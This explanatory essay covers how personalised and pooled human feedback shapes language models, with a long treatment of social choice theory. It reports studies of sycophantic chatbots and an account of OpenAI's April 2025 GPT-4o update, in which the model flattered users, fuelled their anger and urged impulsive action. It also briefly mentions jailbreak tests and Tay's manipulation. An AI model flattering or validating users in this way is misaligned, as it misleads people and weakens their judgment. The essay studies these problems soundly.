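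The models were less steady in debates. After a model had argued for a position, a simulated user agreed or disagreed with it, and personalised replies were more open to the user's view in 70.4 per cent of comparisons. In a further test, one model defended its position through ten rounds of rebuttals. Giving it a description of its opponent had no significant effect on how often it gave up, but it gave up significantly more often when the opponent argued from personal experience. Carla's corrections might well draw on personal experience, for instance if she explained that she had once lost a job over a false accusation.

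Kelley and Riedl also warn that real users may not distinguish warmth from agreement. If a model tells Carla that her anger makes complete sense and then gently suggests she shouldn't have shouted, she may remember only the first part.

### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined being the user whom the Reddit community had found at fault. They read an AI answer that sided with either the user or the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

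Those who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25 per cent) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. For the imagined conflicts, the differences were 62 and 28 per cent. In both experiments people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the same pattern and gives a total of more than 2,400 participants, presumably from the later version of the work in *Science*.

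These percentages compare two chatbots, and no group went without AI advice, so some of the gap may have arisen because the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves. Nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who felt surer of themselves may have been right to. The sycophantic chatbot did mention the other person and their point of view significantly less often, which makes it more plausible that its effect was harmful. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) quotes Cheng's suggestion that people might become worse at handling their relationships, which is a reasonable worry but can't be established from one conversation.

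Braden Hall and William Hart published a similar experiment in 2026, which Lee (2026) describes in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. They had 438 people choose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model in its ordinary state. People who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to return. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

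People may feel they have learned something when they haven't, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. But it suggests that people might rate an adviser lower for making them think. Lee also cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI. Of the 449 who had used it for mental health or counselling, 17.8 per cent said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.

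### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when this kind of approval gained influence over training. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

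OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings had probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

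Users' approval also helped the update through its final checks. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

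OpenAI said that the model's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The later experiments with memory profiles give more reason for concern, at least for some models. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had proposed more personalisation as part of the remedy, because a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. That makes sense when people write the instructions themselves, since Carla can ask for blunt criticism. It's less convincing when a model learns from her ratings, because it could repeat the April mistake on a smaller scale. The problem would also be harder to catch, since each user's model could become flattering in its own way.

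### Adapting to a user without mirroring her

Jain and colleagues argue that a model can personalise its answers without mirroring the user. It can take account of how she sees herself and still give her unwelcome advice, or recognise her political views and also offer one she doesn't hold. Suppose Carla has padded her hotel bill by a large sum and asks whether it matters. She has always treated it as serious when colleagues took that much. A model that mirrored her would say the claim was understandable after a hard trip, whereas one that had adapted to her would apply the standard she uses for everyone else and tell her it was serious.

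Kelley and Riedl provide the best support for this reply, because the models in their test clearly used what they knew about the user and still assigned blame as before. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the more validating answer in 69.3 per cent of the moral disputes when it had a description of the user, but how far it accepted the user's framing did not change significantly. The small effects on GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus in the other studies are less informative, because those tests didn't measure whether the answers suited the user better, and a model that ignored the profile would have scored just as well.

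Attempts to fix the problem after the fact have had mixed results. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model used them. The strongest improved scores on their test by up to 20 per cent, but often made the model worse at using memories it did need, by up to 8.5 per cent. The gentler ones preserved that ability but improved scores by at most 6.7 per cent. Lee describes a more encouraging simulation by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti at Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusions. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut answers affirming a delusion by 73.8 per cent. But a model can follow that instruction without knowing anything about the user's values, and a delusion is much easier to recognise than a self-serving moral judgment.

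None of these experiments tested for flattery directly by giving a model someone's values and a case in which those values count against her, then checking whether it tells her so. Even a model that passed such a test might start to flatter its user if it kept learning from her, since Hall and Hart's participants liked the challenging chatbot less. If Carla gives the answer about her hotel bill a low rating, and the system treats this like any other correction, it will learn to stop applying her standards to her own conduct.

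## What does one model learn when many users' feedback is pooled?

A developer can limit the influence of one user's self-serving ratings by pooling, which means training one model on many users' feedback without tracking who gave it. Carla's low rating for the answer about her hotel bill would then be one among millions. Pooling doesn't remove a bias that many users share, as the GPT-4o update showed. It also creates the problem of training a model to learn a single lesson from people who disagree.

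### One score for people who disagree

Another way to write the Bradley–Terry formula makes it clear that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The formula suits people who share a standard and sometimes make mistakes. If 60 per cent of them choose one answer, it is probably slightly better, and the rest misjudged it. People with opposing values can split the same way even when everyone chooses correctly by their own values, and training produces the same scores in both cases. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the scores describe a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everyone's choices but may not match those of any real person.

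Suppose users compare three answers about what to do when the colleague pads his expenses: report him (A), talk to him first (B) or let it go (C). Strict users, who make up 55 per cent, rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45 per cent are lenient and rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher, and the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair. The table shows how often users choose each answer.

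| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report him | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B: talk to him first | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C: let it go | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

A beats each of its rivals by 55 to 45, but B has the most wins in total because everyone prefers it to C. Training picks B. It adjusts the scores until the wins the formula predicts for each answer add up to the wins that answer really had. For B, this means

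P(B chosen over A) + P(B chosen over C) = 1.45.

When every pair is compared equally often, an answer with more total wins always gets a higher score. Here the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. They predict that B beats A 63 per cent of the time, although A wins most comparisons between the two.

Total wins also decide the winner under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. With two points for first place and one for second, the average points are again 1.10, 1.45 and 0.45. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under certain conditions, one answer gets a higher learned score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

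The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited data and picks pairs uniformly at random. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, with a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a single solution. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Annotators make a limited number of comparisons, some answers come up far more often than others, and a reward model has to generalise from one question to the next. The Borda result is a good guide to what pooling tends to do, but it doesn't predict exactly what a particular model will learn.

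### How a losing answer can decide the winner

If the developer removes C, only the comparison between A and B remains. Users prefer A by 55 to 45, so its score is about 0.20 higher. The model's advice changes from talking to the colleague to reporting him, even though nobody has changed their mind. Much the same happens if C stays on the list but rarely appears in a comparison. The advice can therefore depend on which answers the model happened to write when the developer was collecting feedback.

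B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 per cent of users consider A the worst advice of the three. One could defend the Borda count for favouring compromise or object that it can override a majority. But a developer who trains a reward model may not realise that it has chosen a voting rule at all. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this kind of training can amount to a Borda count even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. Other rules also have flaws, as Arrow's theorem implies, but a developer who knows which rule it is using can at least defend the choice.

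### What the scores leave out

The formula has no term for the person choosing, so it gives the same result whether a 55 to 45 split comes from two cultures with opposing views or from a population in which every group is divided.

Ignoring how strongly people feel can also do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a small annoyance but may leave a poorer student unaware that she could afford to go.

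Averaging everyone's benefit would have kept the grants in the chatbot's answer. If 80 students in 100 each lose one point when the chatbot mentions the grants and the other 20 each gain ten, mentioning them produces a net gain of 120 points, but the answer that includes them loses the comparison by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking does match the average in some cases, such as when personal differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer. The researchers also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since a model that catered to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

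The scores also don't show whether people split because they were confused or because they disagreed on principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data affected people's choices. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, the dataset in which paid workers played the user. In one part, the workers chose the more helpful answer, and in the other the more harmless one. When the researchers trained on one part at a time, the answers themselves explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores. When they combined the parts without labelling which comparisons came from which part, the figure fell to 53 per cent.

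The method can detect a hidden disagreement but can't identify its cause. Careless clicking, ambiguous instructions and a real moral conflict can all widen the range. The right response depends on which it is. A developer could fix confusion by asking clearer questions, but rewording wouldn't resolve a conflict over whether loyalty excuses silence.

The researchers also used the ranges to make a reward model more cautious, by judging each answer by the bottom of its range. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both parts scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of these prompts. The most cautious version did so for 13 per cent, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. Caution makes sense when one side of the disagreement is about safety. On a contested moral question,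 it would tend to favour answers that nobody strongly objects to, which might mean giving no advice.

### Who gives the feedback

People who never rate an answer have no influence on the scores. Suppose A and B are the only answers, and lenient users are twice as likely as strict ones to leave a rating. The lenient users, who are 45 per cent of all users, then supply 62 per cent of the ratings, and B wins although most users prefer A. More ratings from the same people wouldn't correct this.

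*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) studied how much the choice of participants matters. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial issues as well as ordinary requests. Up to four models answered at the start of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale.

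The best model depended on who was rating and what they were talking about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr, another small open model, did well on controversial topics but poorly in unguided conversations. Samples of only 100 people gave very noisy rankings, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance. The models are also long out of date, and the results are better evidence about sampling than about which developer to prefer.

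Participants disagreed about how important value alignment is. Their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 54 and spread widely on both sides. They agreed much more about factual accuracy and helpfulness.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose a model. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, selected the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, models chosen by groups of 100 white participants suited the population as a whole better than models chosen by representative groups of the same size, but suited non-white participants less well.

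Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 per cent chance of giving the answer a participant liked best of those on screen, though this is well above the 25 per cent expected from a random choice among four answers. The sample was also limited to English speakers who did paid online tasks, and it leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

### Which answers people get to choose from

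Recruiting a wider range of people helps less if the answers they choose between are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious user can only pick the least bad, and her choice won't show that she wanted a reply that draws on her faith.

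To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, each with a choice of four answers. The researchers had written or selected three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama. Most requests concerned two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. The 21 language models tested, answering in English, nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. That figure may understate how well ordinary answers suit people, because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose the Llama answer.

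Four answers sampled from the same model in the usual way included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers instead asked the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent. They then trained models to favour each kind of value, using either the usual answers or the varied ones. Models trained on the usual answers beat the original models barely more often than chance, while those trained on the varied answers won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a value easier to learn, but not that people were happier with the resulting models.

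Zhang and colleagues used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It preserves some of the information that pooling discards. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divided on a single question, whereas PRISM had one person per prompt. The dataset also records each person's choices separately, and people explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons. An explanation could distinguish Ben's reason for not reporting from Carla's. But a developer who trains an ordinary reward model on the choices alone loses the explanations and the record of how people differed.

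### How much satisfaction pooling can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit the trained model delivers.

A distortion of 2 means that users get half the benefit they could have had. An answer's benefit to a user ranges from 0 to 1. Each user chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β determines how reliably they pick the one that benefits them more. At β = 5, a user offered one answer with a benefit of 1 and another with a benefit of 0 picks the first 99 per cent of the time.

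Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. The proof works much like the college example. Suppose information about grants has a value of 1 for 9.2 per cent of students and 0 for the rest, while every other answer has a value of 0 for the 9.2 per cent and 0.04 for the rest. With β = 5, the first group nearly always chooses the information, and the second group chooses the alternative only slightly more than half the time. The information therefore wins exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. Its average benefit is about 2.5 times that of any other answer, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, so no method is likely to identify it in a long list of answers.

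In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is 2.53 at β = 5. One method reaches this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee. If training can move the model freely to the highest-scoring answer, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that limit, or 6.4.

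With the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. For example, nearly all the comparisons might involve one popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The scores would then mainly reflect how other answers fare against that one. Because the penalty prevents the model from giving the popular answer, it would have to choose among the others using scores that may rank them wrongly. This example requires a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the two match.

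These are worst cases, so a method with a better guarantee can still do worse on a particular question. In the expense example, Nash learning would choose A, which beats both rivals. But if the strict users think talking to the colleague is nearly as good as reporting him, and the lenient users think reporting him is terrible, B gives more satisfaction on average. The ratio also assumes that one person's benefit can be compared with another's, which is hard to justify for moral convictions. It counts only the benefit to users, so the colleague's interests matter only as far as users care about them.

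Part of the unavoidable loss comes from giving everyone the same mixture of answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the system use what it knows about a user's groups, which may overlap. Their method matches the best possible guarantee within every group at once. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer, the distortion for that group can approach 1, which means no loss. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because people rarely care what strangers drink. The method also doesn't produce a single answer for everyone, so it avoids part of the disagreement instead of resolving it.

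### Protecting the worst-served group

Some developers may want one model for everyone without sacrificing minorities. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training it to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst. If F(π, g) is the average score that group g's reward model gives to the answers of model π, the aim is to find the π that maximises

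min over g of F(π, g),

with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The method first sorts users into groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the users assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups are stable. The developer chooses the number of groups but doesn't need to know anyone's age, religion or nationality. The system then trains the main model in rounds. In each round, it calculates every group's average score and adjusts the model to raise the lowest one, so the group it focuses on can change between rounds.

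Chakraborty and colleagues first tested a single reward model on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 72 per cent of the larger group's choices but only 42 per cent of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance. The model had learned the larger group's preferences, which were often the opposite of the smaller group's.

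They then trained Tulu2-7B, a small open model, on three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the untrained version's from each group's point of view. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| | One reward model, 10:1 data | One reward model, balanced data | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, larger group | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| Pair 1, smaller group | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
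| Pair 2, larger group | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Pair 2, smaller group | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, larger group | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Pair 3, smaller group | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

With MaxMin, the smaller groups gained 10 to 15 points compared with training on ten-to-one data, and the larger groups lost nothing. But the MaxMin model seems to have learned from balanced data, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the smaller groups gained 8 points in the first pair and only 2 to 3 in the others. The test used just 50 prompts, which is too few to draw strong conclusions from the smaller differences.

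The majority lost nothing, but that probably depends on the preferences involved. In an earlier test with GPT-2, a very small model, the larger group wanted positive film reviews and the smaller one wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. Moral advice often can't satisfy both sides. Suppose 95 users give "report" 9 points and "do not report" 5, while another five give them 3 and 4 respectively. MaxMin chooses "do not report" because the worst-served group then gets 4 points instead of 3. Five people gain a point each, 95 people lose four points each, and the average falls from 8.7 to just under 5.

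Deciding which group is worst served is also technically difficult. A Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged. But it could make that group look well served and shift training effort to other groups. A developer therefore has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, and people's choices don't determine what that scale should be.

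### Strategic and hostile feedback

Users who understand how a system combines their feedback may stop giving it honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the expense example, the strict users want A but get B. If they all pretend to prefer C (letting it go) to B (talking to him first), B's total falls from 1.45 to 0.90, C's rises to 1.00, and A wins with 1.10. The lenient users could respond by pretending to prefer C to B as well. C would then win with 1.45, and the model would advise everyone to let it go, although that is nobody's real first choice. One user among millions has little reason to misreport, but an organised campaign might.

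Some people give bad feedback for fun or out of malice. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In some of the messages, Tay was repeating text at a user's request, so it is unclear how much it had learned. Developers now usually collect feedback first and test a new model before release, which gives them a chance to catch such an attack.

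Protecting minorities makes hostile feedback harder to handle. In an ordinary pool, a few hundred hostile users among millions have little effect. Under MaxMin-RLHF, if the system recognised them as a group, they could become the worst-served one, and training would then prioritise their preferences. A developer could filter out feedback that differs sharply from everyone else's, but this, like the filters Jin and colleagues used, might also remove sincere but unusual moral views.

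## Can consistent individual moral views be combined into one consistent view?

Suppose a developer avoids the problems of pooled feedback by getting an honest, complete ranking of the possible answers from every user and recording who gave which. Majority voting may still fail to combine the rankings. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rank three answers about the colleague's expenses.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
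|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Report him | Talk to him first | Let it go |
| Ben | Talk to him first | Let it go | Report him |
| Carla | Let it go | Report him | Talk to him first |

Carla thinks the matter is trivial, but if somebody has to act, she would rather leave it to the company than confront him herself.

Each ranking is consistent. But Ana and Carla prefer reporting him to talking to him, Ana and Ben prefer talking to him to letting it go, and Ben and Carla prefer letting it go to reporting him. The majority's preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Whatever the model advises, two of the three users would prefer the same alternative. Voting on one pair at a time doesn't help, because the order of the votes decides the winner. If the first vote is between "report" and "talk to him", "report" wins and then loses to "let it go". If the first vote is between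 "talk to him" and "let it go", the final winner is "report".

A reward model can't represent this cycle because it gives each answer a single number, and three numbers can't each be higher than the next all the way round. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-to-one split requires two scores to differ by 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but the differences around any cycle of scores add up to zero. The model fits the votes best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts even splits. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, scores can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no cycle. They require only that the answer the majority prefers gets the higher score, so a different formula for turning scores into choices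 wouldn't help.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered any procedure that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and set five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of individual rankings |
| Collective rationality | The collective ranking covers every pair of options and never goes in a circle |
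| Pareto condition | If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two |
| No dictator | No single person gets their way on every pair regardless of what others want |

No procedure meets all five, and the rankings above show roughly why. Suppose Ana and Ben can settle any question on which they agree. (If they can't, a similar argument shows that Carla alone can.) They both put talking above letting it go, so the collective ranking does too. If that ranking puts reporting above or level with talking, it must also put reporting above letting it go, although only Ana prefers that. If it puts talking above reporting, only Ben prefers that. Either way, one person has overruled the other two. By independence, this person will win whenever the three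 divide the same way on that pair of options, whatever they think of the third.

This power then extends to other pairs. Suppose Ana is the one who wins when the choice is between reporting and letting it go. Imagine that she ranks reporting first, Ben and Carla rank letting it go first, and all three prefer letting it go to talking. The collective ranking puts reporting above letting it go because Ana does, and letting it go above talking because everyone does. It must therefore put reporting above talking, however Ben and Carla rank those two. Further steps of this kind show that Ana decides every pair, which makes her a dictator.

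The usual response is to give up independence, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. Pooled training already violates independence, since removing "let it go" from the list could change which of the other two answers won. An and Du point out that adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner under a Borda-like rule, and a language model can easily produce ten versions of the same advice.

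Many voting rules remain possible if the independence requirement is dropped, and they can give different results from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, shown here with the expense answers in place of the original letters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Report, talk, let it go |
| 4 | Report, let it go, talk |
| 9 | Talk, let it go, report |
| 4 | Let it go, report, talk |
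| 2 | Let it go, talk, report |

The Borda count chooses "let it go", with 25 points to 24 for "talk" and 20 for "report". Instant runoff eliminates "let it go", which has the fewest first-place votes, and transfers its votes. "Report" then beats "talk" by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, the 12 to 11 for "report" over "talk", and chooses "talk". All three rules produce a ranking without cycles, but the moral advice depends on which rule is used.

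### Sen's theorem and private conduct

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved a related result about individual rights. He kept universal domain and the Pareto condition and added a modest right for at least two people to each decide one purely personal matter. His example was having pink walls when the neighbours would prefer white. No procedure can always satisfy all three conditions, even if it only has to pick a best option and independence isn't required.

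Sen's best-known illustration concerns a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it |
| Libertine | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather leave the book unread than read it, and that choice is the prude's own affair, which rules out the prude reading it. The libertine would rather read it than leave it unread, and that choice is the libertine's own affair, which rules out nobody reading it. The only remaining option is for the libertine to read it, but both of them would rather the prude did, so that is ruled out too.

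The conflict arises because each of them cares about what the other reads. A developer could avoid it by ignoring preferences about other people's private conduct, though this would sometimes mean overriding something everybody wants. That seems acceptable here, since it's doubtful that the prude's wish to keep a book from somebody else deserves any weight. But a developer can't tell from a rating alone which kind of preference the user has. A user who gives a low rating to frank advice about sex may not want such advice himself, or may not want strangers to get it.

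### When majorities accept the reasons but reject the advice

Rankings leave out people's reasons, so judgments about connected statements suit ethics better. In the original expense case, for example, all three users would report the colleague if and only if the fraud is serious and reporting would do good on balance.

| | Is the fraud serious? | Would reporting do good? | Should one report? |
|---|---|---|---|
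| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts the rule and both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that took the majority's answer to each question would tell a user that the fraud is serious, that reporting it would do good, and that she should report it whenever both are true, but that she shouldn't report it. Legal scholars noticed the same problem in courts where several judges decide a case together.

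In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures for combining judgments on statements connected in this way, such as two premises and the claim that both are true, and set three conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of consistent individual views and give everyone's judgments equal weight. It must also be systematic, meaning that the collective verdict on each statement depends only on people's judgments of that statement, and in the same way for every statement. No procedure that meets all three conditions always produces a complete and consistent set of judgments.

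For three people, the table gives nearly the whole proof. Two of the three accept each of the statements "the fraud is serious", "reporting would do good" and "do not report". A procedure that meets the conditions can depend only on how many people accept each statement, so it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three breaks the shared rule. So does rejecting all three, because that means accepting that the fraud is not serious, that reporting would do no good and that one should report anyway.

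The links between the statements cause the problem. Majority voting works well for a single choice between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only method that meets a short list of attractive conditions for such choices, including equal weight for every vote (cited in List and Pettit 2004).

### Voting on the reasons or on the advice

A developer could put only the premises to a vote and derive the advice from them. The model would then advise reporting and could give reasons that each have majority support, although two of the three users reject the advice. Suppose the rule also required good evidence, and Ana doubted the evidence while Ben and Carla accepted it. Each premise would still pass by two to one, so the model would advise reporting even though all three users think that would be wrong. The method also rewards dishonesty, since in the original case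 Ben could get the advice he wants by pretending to think the fraud trivial.

Voting only on the advice gives "do not report", which two of the three accept, but the model doesn't learn their reasons. A model given only Ben's and Carla's "no" votes has little basis for advice about a large fraud that a report would stop. Ordinary preference training is close to this method, since it mostly records which answers people choose.

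### Restricting the range of views

Cycles can't arise if everyone judges the answers on the same scale and likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. Voting theorists call such preferences single-peaked. Here the scale runs from lenient to strict: let it go, talk to him, report him. Ana's and Ben's preferences are single-peaked, but Carla's aren't, because she puts the middle answer last. If she ranked "talk to him" above "report him", "talk to him" would beat both of the other answers.

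In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proves a similar result for judgments. Suppose people can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. If Carla also doubted that reporting would do good, the order Ana, Ben, Carla would meet this condition. The majority would share Ben's view that the fraud is serious but that reporting it would do no good.

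But a developer can't assume that people's views will fit such a pattern. Many moral questions involve several considerations, such as loyalty and harm, and people who agree about one may disagree about another. Excluding the views that don't fit would leave out people like Carla, whose opinions are unusual but consistent.

### Comparing how strongly people feel

Arrow's procedures use only the order in which people rank the options. If people can also score how strongly they feel, on a scale that means the same for everyone, a developer can add up the scores for each option. The totals are numbers, so ranking the options by total can't produce a cycle. These invented scores fit the three rankings at the start.

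| | Report | Talk first | Let it go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 15 |

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, develop this approach for AI. They describe each answer y to a question x by a list of features φ(x, y), and each person n by a list of weights θₙ that shows how much that person values each feature. The person's score for an answer is φ(x, y) · θₙ, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. If person n's views count for a share wₙ of the total, the collective weights are

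θ̄ = Σ wₙθₙ,

and the collective score is φ(x, y) · θ̄. Finding the best model then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem, to which a developer can add limits on how much any person or group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues support the use of weighted sums with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose collective preferences follow the standard rules for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is. Harsanyi showed that they must then be a weighted sum of individual ones.

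The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and they can change the result. Doubling Carla's scores would leave her ranking unchanged, but the totals would become 18, 16 and 25, and "let it go" would win. Somebody has to decide whether her 10 means as much as Ana's. Some people would also reject the exercise because they think one shouldn't trade a duty such as honesty against other people's wishes at all.

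Users also have a reason to exaggerate. To prevent this, Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a method that counts only which side each person takes on each question. Users then do best by answering honestly, but the method discards the information about strength that removed the cycle. If the questions included all three pairs of expense answers, the majority preferences would form a cycle again.

### Ties and lotteries

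A developer could instead look for the consistent set of views that matches the most individual judgments. In the table of judgments, Ana's, Ben's and Carla's full sets of answers each match five of the nine individual answers, so the method produces a three-way tie. The tie accurately reflects their judgments, but a user who wants advice gets none. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules that elect several winners, so that the model could list a few representative answers in one response and the user could choose among them.

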